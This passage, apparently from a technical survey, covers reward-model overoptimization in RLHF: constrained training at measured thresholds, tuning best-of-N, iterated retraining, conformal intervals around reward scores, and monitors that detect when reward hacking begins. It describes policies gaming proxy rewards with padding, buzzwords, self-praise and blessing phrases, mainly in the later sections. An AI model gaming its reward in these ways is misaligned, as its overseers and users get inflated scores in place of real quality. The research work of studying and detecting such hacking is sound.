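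On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell considerably, while PEPO's rose and stayed high once L was large enough. With the Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and a chi-squared version of DPO won 70.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. These percentages come from each method's best epoch, which an engineer can identify only by judging answers from several epochs. The experiments used UltraFeedback, where the chi-squared version loses its guarantee. The results support using a small ensemble, but not the formula for its size.

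## Stopping at a measured overoptimization point

An engineer who can occasionally measure true reward can find where it peaks and keep the optimizer there, instead of deriving a coefficient. In the simplest version, people rate the policy's answers at intervals and training stops when the ratings fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive. It also works badly when the reward combines several models, because each may stop tracking true reward at a different score. Their method first measures those scores, then trains a policy to reach them without exceeding them.

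### Locating the peak for two rewards

Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model reads a snippet of conversation and writes the next line. Two proxies compare its line with the actual next line. METEOR, a measure from machine translation, scores how well the words, synonyms and phrasing match. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as question or directive, and 0 otherwise.

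The experiment used the average of six other text metrics in place of human judgment. Three measured overlap with the person's reply, and three mainly measured diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose metrics that would rise and then fall as the proxies rose, and weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can find a peak and stay there, but not whether people's ratings would peak in the same place.

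They trained ten policies without a KL penalty, five on each proxy, and recorded all the scores during training. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both cases. To find the joint peak, they fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxy scores and took its highest point, which was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. This point differs from the two peaks found separately because the proxies are correlated and optimizing one also changes the other.

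No single run reached the joint peak, so its location depends on the fit. The fitted surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which has 66 coefficients and can easily fit noise. Moskovitz and colleagues ignored regions with little data, a precaution they describe as purely heuristic.

### Holding the policy at the thresholds

With thresholds θ₁ and θ₂ in hand, they pose a constrained problem:

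maximize v₀(π) subject to vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for each proxy i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on proxy i, and v₀ is its average main reward. In the two most successful versions, v₀ is the negative KL divergence from the original model, so the policy should change as little as possible while reaching both thresholds.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight μᵢ, its Lagrange multiplier, and combine everything into one expression:

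L(π, μ) = v₀(π) + μ₁ · (v₁(π) − θ₁) + μ₂ · (v₂(π) − θ₂)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. With a step size η, each multiplier changes by

μᵢ ← max{μᵢ + η · (θᵢ − vᵢ(π)), 0}

While a proxy score is below its threshold, its multiplier grows, which gives that score more weight in training. Once the score passes the threshold, the multiplier shrinks. With η = 1, an intent score of 0.40 raises its multiplier by 0.08 per update, and a score of 0.50 lowers it by 0.02. If the multiplier reaches zero, that proxy has no effect on training until its score falls below the threshold again. If the constraint is an equality, the multiplier can also become negative, and the policy then loses reward for scoring too high.

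With one proxy, this is a search for β. For a fixed positive μ, maximizing −KL + μ · (v − θ) gives the same policy as the usual penalized objective with β = 1/μ. The update finds the β at which the policy earns a proxy reward of θ, much as Ziegler and colleagues' controller finds the β that gives a target KL, but θ comes from measurements of true reward. With two proxies, the multipliers also set each proxy's weight, which an engineer would otherwise tune by hand.

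In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues bound each multiplier to a fixed range, 0 to 1 for inequality constraints, and give the KL term a weight of 2 minus the sum of the two bounded multipliers. If both thresholds are set too high to reach, both multipliers approach 1 and the KL term's weight approaches 0, which leaves almost no pessimism.

In an idealized version of the problem, the average of all the policies visited during training provably converges to the solution, but the last policy, which an engineer would normally keep, may not. The theory also doesn't guarantee anything about true reward, because the thresholds depend on measurements that may be inaccurate.

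The thresholds also came from runs without a KL penalty, whereas the final policy's KL divergence stays small. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. If the same holds here, the constrained policy stops somewhat short of the peak, which is safer than overshooting it.

### What the constraints achieved

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the thresholds with ordinary PPO:

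| Method | What the policy pursues | Role of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | weighted sum of the proxies, with a KL controller | none |
| μ-PPO | smallest KL divergence | each proxy score must reach its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | smallest KL divergence | each proxy score must equal its threshold |
| All-PPO | weighted sum of the proxies, with a KL controller | each proxy score must stay below its threshold |
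| PPO-SAT | smallest weighted squared distance from the thresholds | they are the target |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO's intent score had continued to rise past its threshold, which an inequality permits. All-PPO did less well, apparently because its training was unstable. In one run, its multipliers and scores swung widely back and forth.

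For a fair comparison, PPO and PPO-SAT each got ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the thresholds. But PPO's ten runs varied the weights of the two proxies, while its KL target seems to have stayed at 0.5. The evaluation score had also peaked at a particular KL divergence in the earlier runs, so an engineer could have measured a KL target the same way. We don't know whether PPO would then have caught up.

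Moskovitz and colleagues tuned both PPO and ξ-PPO for 128,000 steps of training. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO, the constrained method, was more stable after step 128,000. This is an advantage over a tuned weight, which an engineer chooses to suit a particular length of training.

They also tested thresholds 10% lower and 10% higher. With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With the higher ones, training ignored the KL term and overoptimized the proxies. Setting the thresholds at the joint peak also gave better results than setting them at the two separate peaks. These tests support the fitted location to within about 10%, at least for this model and this evaluation score.

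The models were weak. In one sample, a doctor tells a patient that an examination is necessary, and the patient in the original conversation agrees. ξ-PPO's policy instead generates a question about a fever, and PPO-SAT's generates a request for the doctor's name. When replies are this poor, a higher average of text metrics is not much evidence of a better conversation.

### Searching within a single run

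Ten preliminary runs are a lot to spend on two numbers. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also searched for the thresholds during training with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only measurements of the evaluation score and no gradients. For two thresholds, it works with a triangle of three threshold pairs:

1. Train the policy to each pair in turn and measure the evaluation score there.
2. Reflect the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two, and train to the new pair.
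3. If the new pair is the best so far, try going further in that direction. If it is still the worst, try a point closer to the other two.
4. If nothing helps, shrink the triangle towards its best corner and continue.

The search starts near the original model's scores because random starting points produced pairs of scores that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The policy also gets at most an eighth of the run to reach any one pair.

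The search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for the ten preliminary runs and one final run, and its evaluation scores were strong. Its path usually followed the surface fitted earlier. One run settled on a lower, local peak, while others found the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the region of reachable threshold pairs is small, so the first triangle has a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. The search could be much harder with more than two proxies or a larger region.

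Both versions require measurements of the true reward. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they compare has this weakness, and they suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings.

### Choosing N or a temperature from labeled answers

With best-of-N sampling, an engineer can label one set of answers and calculate the average true reward at every N. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called HedgeTune in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

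Let u be the percentile of an answer's proxy score among the reference policy's answers, so that u = 0.99 means a higher score than 99% of them. Let t(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. The best of N answers has a percentile below u with probability u^N, because all N answers must fall below u. The average true reward of the selected answer is therefore

f(N) = ∫ t(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

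At the best N, the derivative is zero:

∫ t(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N · log u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/N), which is 0.99 at N = 100, and negative below it, so increasing N moves probability from answers below this percentile to answers above it. At the peak, this shift no longer increases true reward.

For example, take t(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises with the proxy up to about the 96th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the very top. The integral gives f(N) = N/(N + 1) − 0.5N/(N + 100):

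| N | 1 | 8 | 15 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

HedgeTune solves the condition numerically and would return N = 15. It needs only pairs of proxy and true scores, not the language model itself. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a language-model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

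They also apply the method to two relatives of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(h · u), where h is an inverse temperature that the paper calls λ. At h = 0 the result is an ordinary answer from the reference policy, and at very large h it is the best of N. The derivative of expected true reward with respect to h is the average covariance between true reward and proxy percentile within a group of N answers, weighted by each answer's chance of selection. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, and the engineer should raise h. The best h is where the covariance reaches zero. As with Huang and colleagues' κ, the engineer can then use a large N without being less pessimistic.

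Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, varies the number of answers at random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean q, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. The selected percentile has the density

(q · u + 1) · exp(q · (u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is close to the tilted policy π* with the percentile as the reward, whose density is proportional to exp(u/β). When the two have the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats, so Best-of-Poisson nearly achieves the optimal trade-off between percentile and KL divergence without any training. Its best q is where the average of t(u) · [u − 1 + u/(q · u + 1)] is zero.

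### Is there only one peak?

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward, f(N), has at most one turning point as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it can't be correct in that form. Suppose the true reward is t(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰⁰, which is bounded and non-negative. Then f(N) rises to 0.68 at about N = 5, falls to 0.39 at about N = 130, and rises again to 0.93 at N = 10,000. The conclusion holds if t(u) itself rises and then falls only once.

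Gao and colleagues' riddle had such a second rise. Averages over many prompts are smoother, so it is reasonable in practice to assume a single peak. But an algorithm that looks only for a zero derivative can also return a minimum. The same labels are enough to plot f(N) for all N, so an engineer should check the plot.

### How many labels HedgeTune needs

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. From about N = 50 onwards, soft best-of-N with the best h got about 10% more true reward than best-of-N, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers.

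They then used proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained following Coste and colleagues. They found the best N or q wherever true reward rose and then fell, and soft best-of-N reached the peak without the later decline. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was h = 0, which ignores the proxy.

These experiments covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, or about 10 million gold scores. Human labels are far scarcer, and an engineer who labels randomly chosen answers would waste most of the labels. At N = 100, the selected answer is in the top 1% of proxy scores 63% of the time, but only 10 of 1,000 random answers are. Proxy scores are easy to compute, so it makes sense to score many answers, label mostly the high-scoring ones, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

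### After the reward model changes

A threshold on the proxy reward applies only to the reward model it was measured on, because retraining can change the zero point and scale of the scores. A KL limit doesn't depend on either, but the true reward may peak at a different KL distance after retraining.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tracked the peak through four rounds of retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. A 70-million-parameter proxy learned from these labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against the proxy. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could move very far.

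In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, however Wolf and colleagues combined the preference data. A KL limit measured in the first round would therefore have been needlessly strict by the fourth. Keeping that limit would have been safe, but it would have lost some of the benefit of the new labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from pooling the data from all rounds and restarting each time from the original policy.

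Going past the peak does more harm when each round continues from the previous policy. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies worked better on average, but the most overoptimized runs still did not recover.

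This is also a risk for the Nelder–Mead search, which uses one policy throughout. If the search tries thresholds that are too high, the policy may not fully recover when the thresholds come down, and later measurements will then look worse than they should. Saving the policy before each trial would avoid the problem.

### Looking for the point without true-reward labels

Since labels are the main expense, researchers have looked for warning signs that don't need them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes using early-stopping indicators to halt training before it collapses.

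Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose one such indicator. Their reward model compresses each answer into a representation z that should keep only what matters for preferences. They fit a normal distribution, with mean m and covariance Σ, to the representations of the original model's answers. The squared distance of a new answer is then

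(z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m)

which resembles the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' penalty. If the representations really are normally distributed, only 1% of the original model's answers exceed a known cutoff. The indicator is the share of the trained policy's answers beyond it.

Answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues propose using the indicator to tune settings and to stop training early. The 1% cutoff classifies single answers, so the engineer still has to decide what share of outliers should end the run. Like Yu and colleagues' penalty, the indicator also reacts to good but unusual answers, which could stop training too early.

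Other researchers look for the start of reward hacking in training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created cases where the start is known. A language model judged answers against written criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 points whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Six of eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking. It began at step 68 for blessing phrases in medical answers and at step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task, so a stopping time measured with one flawed judge can be badly wrong for another.

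The order was partly predictable, because hacking began earlier when the feature and good answers tended to occur together during the first 60 steps. But calculating how strongly they were associated requires the unbiased score and knowledge of which feature to watch, and an engineer usually has neither.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads prompts, answers and visible scores from the logs, but not the unbiased score. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the exploitation began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates of the starting point were off by 4, 5, 6, 7, 16 and 82 steps. The largest miss was in a run where hacking spread so gradually that the reference range covers 142 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, detected hacking in only three of the six runs.

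The agent needs logs from after hacking starts, so it can help the engineer choose a checkpoint to go back to, but not decide when to stop the next run. Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking by the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the feature. True quality can still be rising at that moment, so it isn't the same as the overoptimization point. Their main comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

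A real forecast would have to come before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes forecasts of how a policy will respond to edits of its reward model. The forecasts ranked deliberate edits correctly for the first 30 steps, but the order had reversed by step 200. Real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. Overoptimization usually appears late in training, so a forecast that fails late is of limited use for setting a stopping point.

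### Noisy measurements near a flat peak

An engineer who does collect labels has to find the peak of a curve that is almost flat near its peak. The earlier reinforcement-learning curve peaks at 106 nats, where the gain in true reward is 3.1, and the gain stays within 0.1 of that maximum from 64 to 169 nats. In the best-of-N example, N = 8 and N = 30 both come within about 0.02 of the best result.

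Such differences are usually too small to detect with human labels. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points with 400 comparisons, and 0.5 points with 10,000. Even with 10,000 comparisons at each of two checkpoints, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 0.7 points.

Fortunately, an error in the location doesn't necessarily cost much. Suppose that the curve is a parabola of known curvature near its peak. The engineer measures true reward at two points, equally far to the left and right of the peak, where it is lower by Δ. If each measurement has a standard error of σ, the expected loss from stopping at the estimated peak is

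σ² / (8Δ)

With σ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.01 when Δ = 0.1 and about 0.1 when Δ = 0.01. The measurements should therefore include points well below the peak on both sides. In reinforcement learning, this means training past the peak and then returning to a saved checkpoint.

A rule that stops a run at the first signs of decline has little data from after the peak. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) stop a run after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keep the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on simulated training curves, in which 60% of the RLHF runs eventually overoptimized. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the share of stopped runs that were really overoptimizing fell from 100% to 81%, and the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule caught fell from 100% to 70%. Requiring four falls instead of two almost never stopped a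 run, because evaluating only every 15% of training left too few evaluations after the peak.

Zhang and colleagues' healthy runs kept improving, which makes a false alarm less likely than on a plateau. If the true reward is constant and the errors are independent, six measurements contain two consecutive falls 52% of the time, so the rule would stop about half of all runs by chance, however small the noise. Stopping does no harm if the plateau is permanent, but if the reward would have risen again, the engineer misses that improvement.

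The highest measured score also tends to overstate how good the chosen checkpoint is. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the top score is too high by 1.5 standard errors on average, so measuring the chosen policy's quality requires fresh labels. As in tuning λ, the judge must not share the proxy's errors, or the measured peak will probably lie beyond the real one.

Going too far usually does more harm than stopping short, so an engineer who can't tell two checkpoints apart should keep the earlier one. Statisticians often choose among models in a similar way, taking the simplest one whose score is within one standard error of the best. The equivalent here is to take the earliest checkpoint whose measurement is within one standard error of the highest. With few labels, the standard error is large, so the chosen checkpoint is earlier.

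## Conformal intervals around reward scores

The methods described so far either tune the multiple k in a lower confidence bound or derive it from formulas with unknown constants. Conformal prediction can set k from measured errors. The user chooses how often an interval may miss the true value, and a set of labeled examples determines how wide the interval must be.

### Split conformal prediction

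The procedure needs a trained reward model and a calibration set, which consists of n answers with known true rewards that the model did not see in training. It has three steps:

1. For each calibration answer, compute the residual, which is the absolute difference between true and proxy reward.
2. Sort the residuals from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miscoverage rate. Call it q.
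3. Give each new answer the interval from its proxy reward minus q to its proxy reward plus q.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest residual. If that residual is 1.4, a new answer with a score of 2.0 gets the interval from 0.6 to 3.4.

If the answers are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would leave their joint distribution unchanged, then the new answer's residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among itself and the 99 calibration residuals, ignoring ties. The interval contains the true reward when that rank is 90 or lower, because the new residual then does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration residual, and misses it otherwise. The interval's coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

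The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the errors or the quality of the reward model, though a bad reward model gets wide intervals. But the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 99 answers, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 answers by about 1. At α = 0.01, the calibration set needs at least 99 answers, because with fewer the position exceeds n and q is infinite.

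This is the "split" version, which trains the model once. Full conformal prediction requires much more computation, and *Conformal bandits* (2025) calls it impractical for models that must update frequently.

Computing residuals, like computing Huang and colleagues' ε, requires true rewards on the proxy's scale, so researchers use numerical ratings instead of pairwise preferences. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds conformal intervals around a language model judge's ratings and uses their width to measure uncertainty. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several judges. The coverage guarantee applies to the label, even if the label is flawed. For example, if labelers overrate long answers, a reward model that does the same has small residuals on them. *CS-WCP* (2026), which applies conformal methods to judges under changing conditions, warns that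 coverage does not show that a judge is unbiased or accurate.

### Why equal widths change nothing

Using the lower end of the interval as a pessimistic reward changes no ranking in the procedure above, because it subtracts the same q from every answer's proxy reward. Best-of-N selects the same answer. In GRPO, the group mean falls by q along with every score, so the advantages stay the same. In the tilted policy π*, the factor exp(−q/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x), and cancels. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 could therefore make the intervals much wider and still produce exactly the same policy.

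Conformal intervals can act as pessimism only if their widths differ between answers. One way to vary the widths is to divide each residual, before sorting, by a measure u of that answer's uncertainty, such as the standard deviation across an ensemble. The interval becomes the proxy reward plus or minus q · u, and its lower end is a lower confidence bound with k = q. The choice of α and the calibration data then determine k.

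In the earlier example, answer A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and answer B scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. If calibration gives q = 1.5 at α = 0.1, the lower bounds are 1.7 and 1.1, and A wins. If it gives q = 0.6 at α = 0.4, they are 1.88 and 2.0, and B wins. The engineer no longer chooses k directly, but α still determines which answer wins. The method does not link α to the true reward of the resulting policy.

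Intervals can also have the right average coverage but the wrong width for some answers. Lists made up about 8% of Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data but about half of the optimized policy's answers. If intervals missed the true reward for every list and for 2% of the other answers, they would still have more than 90% coverage on the data, but they would miss for about half of the policy's answers.

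### A reward model that outputs quantiles

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM that learns a separate width for each answer. Their reward model outputs a series of quantiles instead of one score. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating of such an answer should stay below 90% of the time. To learn the quantile at level τ, the model minimizes

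τ · max(0, u) + (1 − τ) · max(0, −u)

where u is the rating minus the prediction. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the loss is smallest where nine in ten ratings lie below the prediction. The median serves as the proxy reward.

The quantiles divide the scale into bins of equal probability. Suppose an answer's quantiles at levels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% are 1, 2, 2.4, 3 and 6. The shortest single bin runs from 2 to 2.4, the shortest block of two adjacent bins from 2 to 3, the shortest block of three from 1 to 3, and the block of all four from 1 to 6. A calibration answer's conformity score is the number of bins in the smallest of these blocks that contains its actual rating. A rating of 1.5 would have a conformity score of 3.

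Calibration sorts these scores instead of residuals and chooses a number of bins by the same rule as before. If that number is three, each new answer gets the shortest block of three bins for that answer. The block is narrow where the quantiles are close together and wide where they are far apart. The rank proof still applies, so average coverage is at least 1 − α.

Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 1 − α for nearly every individual answer as the data grow. Optimization requires this guarantee, but the proof assumes that the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and that the distribution of ratings has a single peak. The first assumption is in doubt for unfamiliar answers. Calibration sets a single number for all answers, so differences in width come entirely from the neural network. The network learns how much the ratings of familiar answers vary, but nothing in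 its loss makes the quantiles spread out where it has no data.

### From width to training signal

UARM doesn't use the lower end of the interval as the reward. It treats the width as a measure of noise and reduces the influence of noisy scores in GRPO. For answer i with score rᵢ and interval width φᵢ, the calculation is

noiseᵢ = (φᵢ / z)²

signal = max(0, variance of the group's scores − average noise) + a tiny constant

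advantageᵢ = [signal / (signal + noiseᵢ)] · (rᵢ − group mean) / √signal

where z is the normal quantile for the chosen coverage, 1.645 at α = 0.1. The fraction in square brackets has the same form as the earlier formula for selection on noise.

The first formula overstates the noise. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends z = 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by z gives twice the standard deviation, and squaring that gives four times the variance. The correct formula divides the half-width by z. Pan and colleagues use the half-width when they first define uncertainty, so the full width here may be a slip.

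Their own example shows how much this matters. A policy writes four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a padded answer full of buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. These figures imply a variance of about 44. Pan and colleagues expect UARM to reduce the padded answer's advantage to nearly zero, but they give no interval widths. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the other three answers and either 5 or 10 for the padded one:

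| Noise in the padded answer's score | Calculation | Advantage of the good answer | Advantage of the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | 1.66 |
| 5 | half-width | −0.16 | 1.08 |
| 5 | full width, as published | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 10 | half-width | −0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10 | full width, as published | about 0 | about 0 |

In the last row, the estimated noise exceeds the variance of the scores, so the signal falls to the tiny constant and the policy learns almost nothing from the group. With the published formula, this happens whenever the true average noise is more than a quarter of the group's variance. The factor of four therefore acts as a hidden and fairly strong pessimism coefficient.

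The other rows show a more basic problem, which is that UARM discourages the good answer more than ordinary GRPO does, because the padded answer's score still raises the group mean to 9. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *STAR-GRPO* that down-weighting an answer after the mean is computed cannot undo its effect on the others. Leaving the padded answer out would lower the mean to 5.3 and give the good answer a positive advantage.

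UARM also never changes the sign of an advantage. It still encourages a padded answer, though less, and it discourages an uncertain answer less if the score is below the mean. Using the lower end of the interval as the reward could change the sign. With a noise of 10, the lower end is 3.6 for the padded answer, 7.2 for the good one and 4.3 on average for the group, so training would encourage the good answer and discourage the padded one.

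In UARM, the declared error rate α has little effect on the strength of pessimism. A smaller α widens the interval but also raises z, and for normally distributed ratings the two changes cancel.

### What Pan and colleagues measured

The experiments used three datasets with numerical ratings: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for severity of harm. Pan and colleagues held out 20% of each training set for calibration. For each method, they ranked the test answers by estimated uncertainty, kept the most certain half, and measured how well the scores predicted the ratings in that half. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the scores explain:

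| R² on the most certain half | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Plain split conformal prediction | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Plain split conformal prediction did little better than a random half, as expected, because its intervals normally all have the same width. UARM did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the best competitor was much smaller than that competitor's lead over a random half. R² depends on how much the ratings vary within the half each method selects, but UARM also had the smallest average errors. The comparison doesn't include how often the intervals contained the rating.

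Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves downstream alignment. The June 2026 version contains no policy-training results to support this. All the reported experiments score existing answers, and in the final paragraph the researchers leave wider tests of online RLHF to future work. They also acknowledge that a severe shift in the policy's answers may make the intervals less reliable.

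### Training on intervals

The available evidence on training with UARM comes from a competing team. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, compare each pair of answers in a group. Let cᵢ be the midpoint of answer i's interval, hᵢ half its width, and h₀ a reference width that the engineer chooses. For a group of G answers,

advantageᵢ = (1/G) · sum over the other answers j of (cᵢ − cⱼ) · h₀ / (hᵢ + hⱼ + h₀)

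A wide interval weakens every comparison that involves it. In the example with the padded answer, a noise of 10 and h₀ = 1 would give the good answer an advantage of about +0.6, which corrects the sign, but the padded answer would also get about +0.6. The answer with the highest midpoint always has a positive advantage, however wide its interval, so this method isn't fully pessimistic either.

Lee and colleagues first tested the rules on a toy task in which GPT-2 chooses one of ten words according to a hidden ranking. All methods built their intervals in the same way. The plain rewards below use Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the accuracies are means and standard deviations over three runs:

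| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 30.3% ± 7.7 |
| Midpoint | 31.8% ± 14.1 |
| Upper end | 29.8% ± 4.8 |
| UARM's reweighting | 20.4% ± 3.6 |
| Pairwise comparison | 39.4% ± 7.7 |

The lower end did no better than the upper end, so there is no sign that pessimism helped. Ordinary GRPO on the midpoints, without UARM's reweighting, reached 24.0%. With only three runs each, most of these differences could be due to chance. Every method's intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time, so good coverage doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

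They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,024 labeled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabeled questions from other fields. Pairwise comparison averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on others, while UARM averaged 39.1% and 50.0%. Each result came from a single run. The test was also poorly suited to UARM because the reward model learned from labels of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The true quantiles of such a label can only be 0 or 1, so they convey little about the degree of uncertainty.

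The strength of Range-GRPO depends on h₀. Lee and colleagues chose 0.2 for the toy task by validation accuracy and used 1 in the main experiment, so h₀ is also tuned.

### When the policy moves away from the calibration data

The rank proof requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration answers, but training a policy changes the answers it produces. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement-learning data in general.

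If people would rate a given answer the same way whichever policy wrote it, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new answers. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of answers, and it is at most √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, 90% intervals therefore still have at least about 68% coverage. At 2 nats or more, the bound guarantees no coverage, and Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets were between 6 and 10.

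The bound describes the worst case, and actual coverage can be much higher. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct, then checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key. The estimates differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the method isn't conformal, and checking that the estimates were still calibrated required the answer key.

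### When the optimizer picks the highest score

Coverage also fails if the candidates are exchangeable with the calibration data but the optimizer returns only the highest-scoring one. Choosing the highest score favors answers whose scores are inflated by noise, and the intervals for those answers are more likely to miss the true reward.

Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with variance 1, and every answer gets a correct 90% interval of ±1.645. The selected answer's interval then contains its true reward this often:

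| N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for the selected answer | 90% | 75% | 44% | 19% |

Nearly all the misses are overestimates. Each interval is valid for a randomly chosen answer, but not for the one the optimizer chooses.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that at N = 64 about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. Errors in so small a group barely affect average measures of calibration. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models that control robots, where a larger N increasingly favored candidates with overoptimistic scores. But overestimated scores don't always make the selected answers worse, and in the table above, true reward keeps rising with N. In Gui and colleagues' tests on public data from several fields, actual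 failures at the top of the score range were rare and all occurred in code generation.

For best-of-N, the engineer can restore coverage by running the whole selection on each calibration prompt, labeling only the selected answer, and computing q from the residuals of those answers. If new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, coverage for the selected answers is again at least 1 − α. This method requires new labels whenever N, the policy or the reward model changes.

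Another option is to make all N intervals hold at once by using α/N for each. With N = 100 and α = 0.1, each interval may miss only one time in 1,000, which requires at least 999 calibration answers. In the normal example, this doubles the interval width. But if all the intervals have equal width, neither repair changes which answer is selected. Both correct the estimate of how good that answer is, which could help an engineer decide whether to use it.

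### Reweighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction addresses the shift in the policy's answers. It gives each calibration residual the weight

w = probability of the answer under the new policy / its probability when the calibration data were collected

and takes q to be the smallest value such that residuals up to q carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new answer's own weight, which the method assigns to an infinite residual because the true one is unknown. If the weights are exact and the new policy gives no answers that the old one could never give, the coverage guarantee holds again.

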